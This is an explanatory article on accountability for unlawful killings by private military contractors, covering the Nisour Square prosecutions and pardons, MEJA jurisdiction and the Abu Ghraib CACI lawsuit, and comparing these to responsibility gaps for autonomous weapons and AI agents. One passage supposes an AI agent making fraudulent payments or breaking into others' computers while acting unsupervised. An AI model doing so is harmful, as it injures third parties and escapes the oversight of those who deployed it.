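# Accountability for killings by private military contractors, and what it shows about autonomous weapons and AI agents

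## What is an accountability gap, and who normally answers for an unlawful killing in war?

An accountability gap exists when a serious wrong happens and nobody has to answer for it. The phrase is used in two debates. One is about private military and security companies, which states hire to guard, interrogate and sometimes fight. When their employees kill or torture unlawfully, courts have often had trouble holding them accountable. The other debate is about machines. If a weapon that picks its own targets kills the wrong person, or an AI system acting for a company or a government does serious harm, some philosophers and lawyers doubt that anybody would be responsible. The two debates have been mostly separate, although the same armies use both contractors and increasingly autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Laura Dickinson, in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*,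 found few studies, if any, of the legal problems that arise when armies combine the two.

Both debates rest on a comparison with the ordinary soldier, for whom the law has fairly settled answers.

### Four routes to an answer

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflicts are fought, permits some civilian deaths that result from attacks on military targets. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for an attacker may also lack the mens rea, or guilty state of mind, that a crime requires. Neither applies to a soldier at a checkpoint who shoots a driver dead, knowing that the driver is a civilian and poses no threat.

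The most familiar route is a criminal trial. A factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Penal Repression of Serious Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sets out states' legal duties. In a war between states, wilful killing is a "grave breach" of the Geneva Conventions, and every state party must search for anyone suspected of committing or ordering it and put them on trial, whatever their nationality. In a civil war the treaties demand less, but customary law still treats serious violations as war crimes, to which no time limit applies. It obliges states to investigate those that their own nationals or forces may have committed, or that took place on their territory.

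The International Criminal Court takes a case only when a state is unwilling or genuinely unable to deal with it in its own courts. Under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, it can try only natural persons, not armies, states or companies. A conviction usually requires intent and knowledge. Superior orders excuse a soldier only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Whoever gave the order is liable too. Such prosecutions do happen, and ABC Nyheter reported in July, in *Ukrainsk offiser anklaget for å ha beordret drap på sivile* (2026), that a former senior Ukrainian officer stands accused of ordering soldiers to kidnap and kill two civilians.

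The driver's family might instead bring a civil claim for damages. They don't need a prosecutor to act, they usually have to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true, and they can sue an organisation. But such claims are often hard to bring against soldiers, because many legal systems redirect them to the state, and a state is generally immune in foreign courts for what its armed forces do.

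State responsibility is separate from individual criminal responsibility, and the Rome Statute expressly leaves it unaffected. A soldier's act counts as the state's act, so an unlawful killing puts the state in breach of international law and obliges it to make reparation, even if nobody ever finds out which soldier fired. But the claimant is normally another state, so unless a human rights court has jurisdiction, the victim's family depends on its own government to take up the matter.

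The last route is internal to the armed forces. Commanders must prevent breaches and, where necessary, punish them. According to *Duty of commanders* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, this duty covers other persons under their control as well as their own troops. The result may be a reprimand, a discharge or a referral to a military court, or an inquiry that changes the rules for checkpoints without blaming anyone. This route is the most likely to prevent another shooting, which is partly why the ICRC's casebook warns against looking at the law of war through criminal law alone and describes prosecution after the event as "an admission of failure". But inquiries need staff, and Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told The Intercept (2026) that cuts to staffing and funding had left the Pentagon unable to carry out its plan on civilian harm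 properly. Jacobs was citing an inspector general's report, though she is also a political opponent of the administration that made the cuts.

All four routes can apply to the same shooting. For example, a court may convict the soldier while the state pays compensation and the army rewrites its orders.

### Command responsibility

An officer who orders the shooting is guilty in the ordinary way. Command responsibility is for the officer who gave no such order and let it happen. The doctrine took shape in the trials after the Second World War, and the ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* treats it as customary law in wars between states and civil wars alike. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander, or a person who in effect acts as one, criminally responsible on these conditions:

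- The commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes, and the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise that control properly.
- The commander knew that the forces were committing the crimes or were about to, or should have known in the circumstances.
- The commander did not take all the necessary and reasonable measures available to prevent or stop the crimes, or to pass the matter to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

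Suppose the soldier's captain had read reports of two earlier shootings at the same checkpoint and left the same squad there without asking questions. That captain meets all three conditions, even without having wanted anyone dead. A captain who had set clear rules, followed up every report and was taken by surprise would not meet them all. The ICRC stresses that this is not strict liability, because superiors have to take only the steps within their power, and a court may not simply presume that they knew, though it can infer this from the circumstances.

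The same article makes civilian superiors harder to hold responsible. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them, and only if the crimes concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control. Showing that they should have known is not enough. This matters for contractors because the person in charge of a security company's guards is usually a civilian.

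A superior's responsibility depends on effective control, which means the material ability to prevent and punish subordinates' crimes. Even someone with no official position over the perpetrator may have that ability. In the Čelebići judgment, which Case Matrix Network quotes, trial judges at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal based the doctrine on the superior's power to control what subordinates do. The tribunal's judges also held that a superior who knew a crime was coming and did nothing cannot make up for it by punishing the culprits later. They did not require proof that the superior's inaction caused the crime. Article 28 seems stricter about causation because it includes the phrase "as a result of".

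### When the killer is outside the chain of command

If the guard at the checkpoint works for a private security company under a contract with the defence ministry, the guard is outside the chain of command, the line of authority through which orders pass down and responsibility passes up in a state's armed forces. The guard takes instructions from a site manager, who takes them from the company's head office, which has agreed to provide the ministry with certain services for a set price.

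The killing is still a crime, because the duty to punish grave breaches applies to anyone who commits them. But it becomes uncertain which country has jurisdiction to try the guard and is willing to do so. Command responsibility also becomes harder to prove. The army captain may be standing fifty metres away and still have no power to give the guard orders or punish disobedience, in which case the first condition is not met. If the captain does direct the guards in practice, the contract is not necessarily a defence. The site manager plainly has control, but is judged under the more lenient test for civilians.

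The other routes change too. A civil claim may become more promising, because the guard's employer is a company that has money and does not automatically share the state's immunity. State responsibility becomes less certain, because the family's government must first show that the guard's act counts as the state's under the rules of attribution. Dismissal and loss of the contract largely replace military discipline. Dickinson argues that privatisation and autonomous weapons together fragment decisions about the use of force and make accountability for violations much harder to achieve.

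The most often cited count of contractors comes from the US Commission on Wartime Contracting, which reported in 2011 that the United States had employed more than 260,000 at the peak in Iraq and Afghanistan. Contractors at times outnumbered the American troops there. More than four in five were local people or citizens of third countries, and so not obviously within reach of American law. The figure covers everyone on a government contract. Dickinson lists people who built bases, cut soldiers' hair and served meals, as well as those who maintained weapons, interrogated detainees and guarded diplomats. Only a minority were contractors in the narrower sense that matters for unlawful killings, meaning companies and their employees hired for military or security work. In Iraq, these contractors protected fixed sites, guarded convoys, escorted officials and trained police and soldiers, according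 to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The number of contractors has since fallen a long way. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq* records that late in fiscal 2020 the Pentagon had 43,809 contractors in its Central Command area, which includes Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. The latest public figure in the Service's primer, updated in February 2026, is about 20,356, for the second quarter of fiscal 2025. The fall is not quite as steep as it looks, because the peak figure of 260,000 included people working for the State Department and the US aid agency. The Pentagon's own share was about 207,000.

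The latest figure is out of date. It predates the war with Iran that began in February 2026 and the withdrawal of all American forces from Syria in April. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2026) describes that withdrawal and plans to end the mission against Islamic State by 30 September. The Pentagon publishes no comparable census for Africa, Europe or Latin America. It is also unclear how many of the 20,356 carry weapons. Responsible Statecraft (2021) quoted Tina Won Sherman, who led a study of the subject for the US government's auditors, as saying that the department lacked full information on how many private security contractors it had, where they were and whether they were armed. Without that information, the government will have difficulty supervising them.

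### Autonomous weapons and AI agents

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department and the United Nations have both used nearly this wording, though rival definitions exist. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places such weapons at the far end of a scale of human control. A weapon with a human "in the loop" does nothing until a person acts. One with a human "on the loop" does some things by itself while a person watches and can step in. One with the human "out of the loop" both selects and engages targets alone. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area belongs in the last group, even though its owner can switch it off. Most drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot steers them remotely. Weapons that meet the definition, or nearly meet it, are not new. Dickinson counted more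 than thirty countries with automatic defences for bases and vehicles, mostly fixed in place and aimed at incoming rockets and shells rather than at people.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own towards a goal somebody gives it. An agent told to arrange a shipment might look for carriers, write to them, compare their offers and pay one, without anybody approving each step. Most of the harm that an agent could do, such as making a fraudulent payment or breaking into somebody else's computers, involves no weapon. But as with an autonomous weapon, a person decides to start the agent and may not know what it was doing when something went wrong.

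### Gaps of enforcement and gaps of principle

There can be two different reasons why nobody answers for a killing. One is an enforcement gap, where somebody is responsible but no court or authority can or will hold them to account. *Former Syrian colonel unfit for trial in landmark UK crimes against humanity* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a British judge found a former Syrian air force colonel unfit to stand trial on charges of crimes against humanity. If the charges are true, he is responsible, but the court cannot convict him while he remains unfit. The same kind of gap arises when a guard's employer flies him home before the police arrive, or when no witness can identify the soldier responsible.

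In a gap of principle, no person meets the conditions for being responsible. Suppose an officer tests a sentry gun thoroughly, places it on ground that the army has cleared of civilians, and switches it on. A shepherd wanders in, and the gun shoots him because of a fault that no test had revealed. The gun has no mens rea. The officer neither intended the death nor had reason to expect it, and the same may be true of the engineers. Article 28 does not apply, because it makes superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes and a machine commits none. The state may still owe compensation, but no individual is to blame. Philosophers call a gap caused by a machine whose acts nobody could foresee or control a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether any exist. *Warfare* gives the obvious reply that a human chose to use the weapon and is a better candidate for blame than the tool, but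 concedes that this can seem unfair when the machine does something unpredictable.

Small changes to the facts can move a case from one kind of gap to the other. If the officer had seen the gun misfire in testing and switched it on anyway, most people would hold the officer responsible, but the Rome Statute's usual requirement of intent and knowledge might still prevent a conviction. That would be an enforcement gap caused by the wording of the law rather than by a missing witness.

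The remedies differ as well. More investigators, extradition treaties and wider jurisdiction can narrow an enforcement gap. They would not help in the shepherd's case, because even an investigator with unlimited powers would find nobody to charge. The options there are either not to field the weapon or to change the conditions of liability, for example by making whoever fields it pay without proof of fault.

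## Can contractors be prosecuted for unlawful killings?

American prosecutors have convicted private contractors of killing civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, but only rarely. The best-known convictions, for a shooting at Nisour Square in Baghdad in September 2007, ended in presidential pardons. The last verdict in that case came more than eleven years after the shooting, and the prosecution ran into most of the problems that such cases can face.

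### The shooting at Nisour Square

The guards worked for Blackwater Worldwide, a security company hired by the State Department to protect American diplomats in Iraq. On 16 September a car bomb went off near one of those diplomats, and a Blackwater support team with the call sign Raven 23 drove out to help with the evacuation. The team had 19 men, according to a Justice Department letter (2017), and four armoured vehicles. According to *United States v. Slatten* (2017), a judgment of the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, the shift leader, Jimmy Watson, ignored an order to meet the main team at a checkpoint and went instead to Nisour Square, a traffic circle that he wanted to "lock down".

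The convoy and the Iraqi police stopped all traffic. Two or three minutes later, a bullet hit Ahmed Haithem Ahmed Al-Rubia'y, a medical student driving a white Kia, in the forehead. Two Iraqi policemen went to the car and waved at the convoy to stop shooting. When the car rolled forward, the guards fired heavily into it and set it alight with grenades, killing the student's mother in the passenger seat. Then they shot at people further off who were running away or looking for cover. One member of the convoy saw another guard shoot an Iraqi in the stomach while the man had his hands up.

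The guards said that insurgents had attacked them. Someone in the convoy reported incoming fire over the radio, and a Blackwater analyst had warned days earlier that a car of this type might carry a bomb. But other team members could not find any attacker. The Tamil Guardian's *UN criticises Trump after pardon of Blackwater contractors responsible for Iraqi massacre* gives both the Iraqi authorities' count of 17 dead and the FBI's count of 14. American courts have put the toll at 14 dead and 17 wounded.

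### Immunity from Iraqi law

Foreign contractors had immunity from Iraqi courts under Order 17, which the Coalition Provisional Authority (2004), the American-led administration of occupied Iraq, had revised the day before it handed over power. This immunity prevented a trial in Baghdad, even though the victims' families and most of the witnesses lived there.

The immunity protected contractors only for what they did under the terms of their contracts, and no contract called for shooting bystanders. The state that had sent the contractor could also waive the immunity in writing. But that state could instead certify that the contractor had acted under the contract, and Iraqi courts had to accept the certificate as conclusive. In practice, the United States could veto any Iraqi trial of its contractors. Human Rights First's *How to End Impunity for Private Security and Other Contractors* (2008)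 reports that by November 2008 the Bush administration had never waived the immunity. That month, fourteen months after the shooting, the two governments signed an agreement that reportedly widened Iraqi jurisdiction.

Order 17 did not affect American jurisdiction. It left prosecution entirely to the United States, which was thousands of miles from the scene and whose government was paying the suspects' employer.

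### The compelled statements

The State Department nearly ended the case by questioning the guards within hours of the shooting. *United States v. Slough*, a December 2009 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains how. Two days after the first interviews, the guards wrote statements on a form that the department used whenever its contractors fired their weapons. The form warned them that they could lose their place on the contract if they refused. It also promised that prosecutors would not use the statement, or any evidence resulting from it, against them in a criminal case, unless they lied. All five guards whom prosecutors later charged had filled in the same form after earlier shootings.

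Two Supreme Court decisions restricted how prosecutors could use statements made under this promise. *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967) treats a statement made under threat of dismissal as compelled, so the constitutional right against self-incrimination keeps it out of a criminal trial. *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) extends the ban to leads that investigators get from such a statement, and requires the government to prove that it did not use them, which is hard once a statement has circulated. News organisations obtained and published these statements, and two members of the convoy who became key prosecution witnesses read them.

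The prosecutors made things worse by seeking out the statements, even though senior colleagues assigned to advise them on this problem repeatedly warned that they were putting the case at risk. After a three-week hearing with 25 witnesses, the judge found that the government had used the statements to choose its charges, develop leads and obtain the indictment. He called some of the explanations he heard "unbelievable" and dismissed the charges against all five guards without deciding whether they were guilty.

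The form made some sense for an agency managing a contract that wanted to know quickly what its guards had done, but it was a bad way to begin a homicide investigation. The armed forces had criminal investigators and lawyers in Iraq, but Human Rights First's *Department of Justice Continues to Ignore Violent Crimes* (2008) reports that for contractors there was "no systematic hand-off to investigators and then to prosecutors".

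### Revival, trials and appeals

In 2011 the appeals court agreed that the guards had been compelled to make statements in their debriefings, but it told the trial court to determine, for each defendant, how much those statements had affected the evidence. The government brought in new prosecutors and a new grand jury and charged four of the five again: Paul Slough, Evan Liberty, Dustin Heard and Nicholas Slatten.

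According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Slatten*, prosecutors misunderstood the appeals court's order and let the five-year time limit for charging Slatten with manslaughter run out, so the appeals court threw out the charges against him in 2014. Murder has no time limit, and the government then charged him with first-degree murder, a far heavier charge. Slatten argued that this was vindictive, but the courts rejected his claim.

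All four stood trial together in the summer of 2014. After seven weeks of deliberation, the jury found them guilty on all but three counts. Slatten got life in prison. The other three got thirty years and a day, almost all of it under a law that sets a thirty-year minimum for using a machine gun in a violent crime.

The appeal in 2017 undid much of this. Slough had told State Department agents that he had fired at the driver of the Kia and hit him, and that he knew of no earlier shots. That was important evidence for Slatten, who was accused of killing the same driver. But the jury at their joint trial never heard it. Slough had been compelled to make the statement, in the same debriefings that had led to the dismissal of the first indictment, so prosecutors could not use it against him. The D.C. Circuit ruled that Slatten should have had a separate trial and overturned his murder conviction,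 the only one the government had won.

The judges also voted two to one to strike down the thirty-year sentences as grossly disproportionate. The majority reasoned that Congress had aimed the machine-gun law at people who bring weapons to commit crimes, whereas these guards had to carry theirs for work. Judge Judith Rogers disagreed, noting that Slough had faced up to 249 years on his other convictions alone and that most of the team had chosen not to fire.

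The jury deadlocked at Slatten's second trial in 2018, and a third jury convicted him of murder again that autumn. In 2019 he again received a life sentence, while Slough, Liberty and Heard received terms of between twelve and fifteen years. Some of this delay was not a failure, because Slatten had a strong claim to a jury that heard the evidence in his favour, and a soldier before a court-martial would have had much the same claim. But competent prosecutors would have avoided the missed deadline and the careless use of the statements.

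### The pardons

On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four men. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2020) cites their military service and public support for them, including from Pete Hegseth, who became Secretary of Defense in 2025. It also mentions the appeals court's ruling on Slatten's evidence, though he had since been retried and convicted. Most seriously, it says prosecutors had recently disclosed that the lead Iraqi investigator, whom they had relied on to show that none of the dead were insurgents, may have had ties to insurgents. If so, that might have been a reason to reopen the convictions, but a court could have considered it on a motion for a new trial.

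UN human rights experts said the pardons violated American obligations under the Geneva Conventions, and Jelena Aparac, who chaired the UN working group on mercenaries, called them "an affront to justice" (UN News, 2020). The Conventions do not expressly forbid a state from pardoning its own nationals. The experts presumably think that a president who cancels the punishment for serious violations undermines the state's duty to punish them.

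Prosecutors had something else to try after each earlier setback, but the pardons left them no options, because a president can pardon any federal crime and no court can review whether the decision was wise. This weakness has little to do with contractors as such, since a president can also pardon soldiers convicted through the military chain of command. In 2019 Trump had pardoned Clint Lorance, an army lieutenant whom a court-martial had convicted of murdering two Afghans.

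### Which American law applies to a contractor abroad?

The Nisour Square guards also argued that no American criminal law covered them. They lost, but the argument was better than it may sound.

Most American criminal statutes don't apply abroad. Courts-martial used to try civilians who accompanied the armed forces overseas, until the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) and *Kinsella v. Singleton* (1960) that this denied them constitutional rights such as trial by jury. After that, many crimes by such civilians went untried unless the host country prosecuted them. Congress responded in 2000 with the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA), which allows federal courts to try people "employed by or accompanying the Armed Forces" abroad for conduct that would be punishable by more than a year in prison if it occurred on federal territory at home. Among civilian contractors,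 the act originally covered only those working for the Defense Department.

The abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, showed the problem with that limit, because some contractors there worked under an Interior Department contract. In 2004 Congress extended MEJA to contractors of other federal agencies, but only "to the extent" that their employment "relates to supporting the mission" of the Defense Department abroad. Blackwater's guards worked for the State Department, so their case depended on what these words meant.

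The D.C. Circuit read them broadly. The majority asked whether the guards' employment supported the military's mission at the time, not whether the shooting did. By 2007 that mission included rebuilding Iraq's government and economy, and the guards protected diplomats who were helping with this. Blackwater had also taken over escort duties from army platoons, freeing them for other work. Judge Janice Rogers Brown thought this made the limit nearly meaningless. In her view, a contractor outside the Defense Department fell under MEJA only while performing a task that supported the military, and the trial judge had failed to make this clear to the jury. She considered the evidence arguably sufficient but would have reversed the convictions and ordered a new trial. Gordon England, Deputy Secretary of Defense at the time of the shooting, had testified that the guards were not supporting the department's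 mission.

The guards then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. *Slough v. United States Petition for Certiorari* (2018) calls the majority's reading "virtually boundless". The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* frames the issue much more narrowly, as whether there was enough evidence that MEJA covered these defendants. The Supreme Court did not take the case, so the broad reading stood in Washington, but other appeals courts need not follow it. Even the majority declined to say whether MEJA would cover, for example, a State Department caterer who assaulted somebody in Iraq. The majority's reasoning also depends on a large military mission to support, so a guard at an American embassy in a country without one could make the Blackwater guards' argument with a better chance of success. MEJA also excludes citizens and ordinary residents of the host country,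 who made up a large part of the contractor workforce in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In 2006 Congress brought some contractors back under military law. Courts-martial already had jurisdiction over civilians "serving with or accompanying an armed force in the field" in time of war, but the highest military court had ruled in 1970 that this meant a war declared by Congress, and Congress has not declared one since the Second World War. The amendment added "contingency operations", which included Iraq and Afghanistan. In theory, an army commander could now have a contractor arrested and tried in the war zone, without having to persuade a prosecutor in Washington to take the case.

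The test case was *United States v. Ali* (2012). Alaa Mohammad Ali, an interpreter with Iraqi and Canadian citizenship, stabbed another interpreter at an American outpost in Iraq in 2008. MEJA did not cover him because he was Iraqi. He pleaded guilty before a court-martial to lesser offences, including taking a soldier's knife without permission, and was sentenced to five months. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld the conviction. It held that the constitutional rights at issue in *Reid v. Covert* did not protect Ali, because he was a foreigner who had committed his offences abroad and had no substantial ties to the United States.

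The decision left open whether the amendment is constitutional for American civilians, and *Reid* gives them a strong argument that it is not. The legal case for applying the amendment is therefore strongest for foreign interpreters and drivers, and much weaker for Americans like the four guards from Nisour Square. The amendment was already in force when they opened fire, but the government did not use it against them. They could also have argued that they were not accompanying an armed force, since they were guarding diplomats.

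A simpler solution would be to drop the link to the military altogether. In October 2007, less than three weeks after Nisour Square, the House of Representatives voted 389 to 30 to extend MEJA to contractors of every agency working near a military operation, but the Senate did not pass the bill. From 2010, Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative David Price introduced versions of a Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which would have covered serious crimes committed abroad by employees and contractors of any federal agency. One obstacle was disagreement about whether to exempt intelligence work. None of their bills had become law by January 2023, when both men left Congress.

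### How many contractors have faced charges?

The available counts are old and partial, and they measure different things. One comes from a Justice Department letter to Senator Richard Durbin, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) publicised in early 2006. Another comes from the department's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, which the Associated Press (2008) obtained. Rebecca DeWinter-Schmitt, of Amnesty's Business and Human Rights Group in the United States, wrote about special prosecutor John Durham's later review of detainee abuse. Human Rights First compiled its own figures.

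| Source | Period | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | to early 2006 | Referrals to prosecutors of civilians suspected of torture or abuse | 20, leading to 1 indictment |
| Human Rights First | 2001 to January 2008 | Contractors tried for violence or abuse against local people in Iraq or Afghanistan | 1 |
| Human Rights First | to January 2008 | US military personnel court-martialled over deaths of Iraqis | more than 60 |
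| Associated Press | 2000 to April 2008 | Cases in which the Justice Department had acted under MEJA | 12, of which 5 were sex crimes |
| DeWinter-Schmitt | 2009 to 2011 | Cases of alleged detainee abuse involving CIA interrogators and contractors | 101, leading to 2 full criminal investigations |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Some of the MEJA cases also had nothing to do with war zones, such as that of a Defense Department employee in Japan who had sexually abused a child. The comparison with soldiers is also imprecise. Human Rights First estimated that there were at least 35,000 private security contractors in Iraq, and troops outnumbered them by perhaps four or five to one. That alone would lead one to expect more trials of soldiers, but it would not explain a difference of more than sixty to one.

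The only contractor in the table is David Passaro, who worked for the CIA and beat Abdul Wali, an Afghan prisoner who later died in American custody. Prosecutors charged Passaro under a provision of the Patriot Act rather than under MEJA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Contractor Guilty in Beating of Detainee*. He received eight years and four months for assault, according to JURIST's *Judge sentences former CIA contractor* (2007). Prosecutors did not charge him with Wali's death, and the judge said the lack of an autopsy had helped him avoid a murder charge.

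Abu Ghraib is the closest comparison between soldiers and contractors, because they worked in the same prison and allegedly took part in the same abuse. Contractors were involved in 10 of the 44 reported incidents there. Courts-martial convicted 11 soldiers. Army investigators implicated at least five contractors, but prosecutors had charged none of them by November 2008, according to Human Rights First. Some victims sued in civil court instead.

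The gap in MEJA explains only part of this. It may have protected the interrogators on the Interior Department contract, but the interpreters worked for the Army and came under the original Act. Federal laws against torture and war crimes also applied to American citizens abroad, whoever employed them. Proving intent was another obstacle. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA inquiry will target contractors* reports that poor official guidance could undermine prosecutions of CIA interrogators, since the government would have to show that the interrogators meant to cause grave harm. NPR's *Justice Department Launches Investigation Over Detainee Deaths* (2011) reports that one of the two investigations from Durham's review concerned a death at Abu Ghraib in 2003. The Justice Department closed both in 2012 without charges.

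### Why supervisors are hard to reach

Prosecutors charged nobody above the guards for the shooting at Nisour Square. Watson, the shift leader, had taken the convoy there against orders. The appeals judges cited this as a reason to consider the other men less culpable, but the prosecution relied on Watson as a witness. A sergeant who did the same could have faced a court-martial for disobedience alone. A civilian shift leader who ignores a company instruction answers only to his employer, unless prosecutors can show that he took part in the killing or helped with it.

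Army officers, by contrast, had to deal with the consequences of what contractors did but had little authority over them. *Ending a Culture of Impunity for Contract Soldiers* (Harper's, 2008) quotes Brigadier General Karl Horst, who complained about contractors in Iraq in 2005: "They shoot people, and someone else has to deal with the aftermath." An officer in that position lacks the effective control that command responsibility requires.

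State Department officials were closer to having it. Their security office in Baghdad received a report every time a guard fired, so staff there could have noticed a pattern, and the department could have threatened to remove a guard or end the contract. But American federal law has no general offence that would make a civilian official liable for failing to control subordinates. Prosecutors would need to prove that the official had joined in the crime or intended to assist it, and careless supervision is far from enough to prove that. After Nisour Square, the State and Defense Departments agreed to improve the training and tracking of contractors. Human Rights First criticised the agreement for giving the Justice Department, the FBI and the Army's own criminal investigators no role in the early stages of an investigation.

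A chain of command does not guarantee that superiors are held responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Lieutenant Colonel Steven Jordan was the only officer court-martialed over the abuses at Abu Ghraib; the other defendants came from the lower ranks. He was acquitted of failing to control the soldiers there, and his one conviction, for disobeying an order not to discuss the investigation, was set aside on review.

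### Is the existing law good enough?

Some critics of the Justice Department thought the law was already largely adequate. Human Rights First wanted Congress to strengthen it, but argued that existing law "covers most criminal misconduct by most contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan". On this view, talk of legal loopholes gave the department an excuse not to investigate.

The convictions support this reading. Two juries convicted Slatten of murder, and the appeals court upheld jurisdiction over guards whose contract had no formal connection with the Pentagon. In 2011 a jury in Virginia convicted two other contractors, Justin Cannon and Christopher Drotleff, of involuntary manslaughter for shooting at a car in Kabul in 2009. They had been training Afghan soldiers under a Defense Department contract, so there was much less room to dispute whether MEJA covered them. They received prison terms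 of between two and a half and just over three years.

But the Nisour Square prosecutors had unusual advantages. The shooting took place at midday in front of policemen. Iraqi officers began collecting evidence as soon as the convoy left, and found an ammunition magazine with the name "Liberty" written on it. One of the gunners, Jeremy Ridgeway, pleaded guilty and cooperated, and other members of the team testified. The case was also so notorious that the government started again after its first attempt collapsed, and tried Slatten three times.

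Human Rights First read more than 600 classified reports, covering nine months in 2004 and 2005, of incidents in Iraq in which security contractors used force or came under attack. Many of these incidents were no doubt lawful, but by January 2008 no contractor had stood trial for violence against an Iraqi in any of them.

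## Can victims sue the company?

Victims can sue contractors in American courts, but few have won, and two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 changed which claims are worth bringing. In April the court made it easier to sue over harm that the government had not authorised. In June it ended the kind of claim that foreign victims of torture had mainly relied on. Because of the June decision, three Iraqis lost the $42 million that a jury had awarded them against CACI, a Virginia company whose interrogators worked at Abu Ghraib. The Fourth Circuit ordered their suit dismissed on 28 August, eighteen years after they filed it (*Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, 2026).

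### The Abu Ghraib lawsuit

American forces held the three men at the prison in late 2003. In *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement on the dismissal, their lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights describe Suhail Al Shimari as a middle school principal, Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e as a fruit vendor and Salah Al-Ejaili as a journalist.

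The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, set out the facts in an earlier opinion of 12 March 2026. The Army was short of interrogators, and CACI supplied some under the Interior Department contract that had exposed the gap in MEJA. The company had doubts about the qualifications of many of the people it sent. They formally reported to military officers, but in practice there was a "command vacuum", and CACI's interrogators told military police how to treat prisoners. The abuse of the three men included sexual assault, forced nudity, attacks by dogs and long periods in stress positions. CACI's head office received reports of abuse in October 2003 and did nothing to stop it.

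They and a fourth man, whom the trial court later dismissed from the case, sued for damages in 2008 on twenty separate legal grounds. Some came from state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as battery and negligence. Others relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that allows foreigners to sue in federal court over a tort "committed in violation of the law of nations".

Both groups of claims nearly failed several times. A panel of appeals judges threw out the state-law claims in 2011, according to Justia's *Al Shimari, et al. v. CACI Int'l, Inc., et al* (2011), but that ruling did not stand. In 2013 the Supreme Court restricted Alien Tort Statute suits over events abroad. The trial court then dismissed those claims, but the appeals court revived them. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) attributes much of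 the delay to the Supreme Court, which changed the test again in 2021. CACI added to the delay by filing more than twenty motions to dismiss.

The plaintiffs voluntarily dropped their state-law claims after a 2016 appeal, probably because of two Fourth Circuit rulings. In 2014, the court had adopted a broad rule that blocked most state-law claims against contractors in war zones. In 2016, it ruled that courts could judge a contractor's conduct if it was clearly unlawful when it happened, even if the military had been in control. But courts could not judge the conduct if the law had been unsettled and the military had either controlled the conduct or made a sensitive judgment about it. State-law claims could easily fall into this second category. Touching a prisoner without consent, for example, may be battery and still be an interrogation tactic that the Army could lawfully have approved,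 whereas torture could not be lawful whoever approved it. Dropping the claims was sensible at the time, but it left the whole case dependent on one statute.

In 2018 the trial judge dismissed the claims that CACI was directly liable for torture. A first trial, in April 2024, ended without a verdict. By the end of the second, that November, only two claims remained, conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. The plaintiffs argued that CACI's interrogators had agreed with military police to "soften up" prisoners before questioning. They did not allege that anyone from CACI had touched them. They did not have to show that they had met anyone from CACI either, because each member of a conspiracy is liable for what the others do in carrying it out. The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million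 in punitive damages.

CACI's liability was vicarious, meaning it was liable for its employees' wrongs because it employed them, not because of any fault of its own. CACI (2026) stressed this in a later brief. At trial, it had argued that the Army had in effect borrowed its interrogators and should be treated as their employer, and it could point to contracts and organisation charts that put them under military direction. The jury rejected this defence and, as with command responsibility, control in practice mattered more than the organisation chart.

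In March 2026 the appeals court upheld the award by two votes to one. The majority opinion survived for less than six months.

### The Supreme Court's decision in Cisco

The Alien Tort Statute gives federal courts power to hear certain cases, but does not list the wrongs that a foreigner can sue over. When Congress passed it, lawyers recognised the three main offences against the law of nations described by the English jurist William Blackstone: violating a safe conduct (an official promise of safe passage), infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. Hardly anyone used the statute until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a suit over torture in Paraguay. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said that judges could also recognise modern claims if the international rule was as widely accepted and as clearly defined as the rules against those three offences, and if it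 was prudent for a court to act without Congress.

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes, accused the technology company Cisco of building surveillance systems that helped China find and arrest them. The case did not involve contractors in war zones. The appeals court had let the claims go forward, but on 23 June 2026 six Supreme Court justices ruled that courts may not create any new causes of action under the statute. The justices could have decided only whether the statute covers those who help others commit abuses. They did not revisit the three offences from Blackstone.

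Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, gave two main reasons. Suits over international law tend to affect foreign policy, which is the responsibility of Congress and the president, and Congress should decide who can sue for what. She added that Congress had already created one remedy for torture, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, and had chosen to keep it narrow. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it and of shutting out nearly everyone who might sue over a violation of international law.

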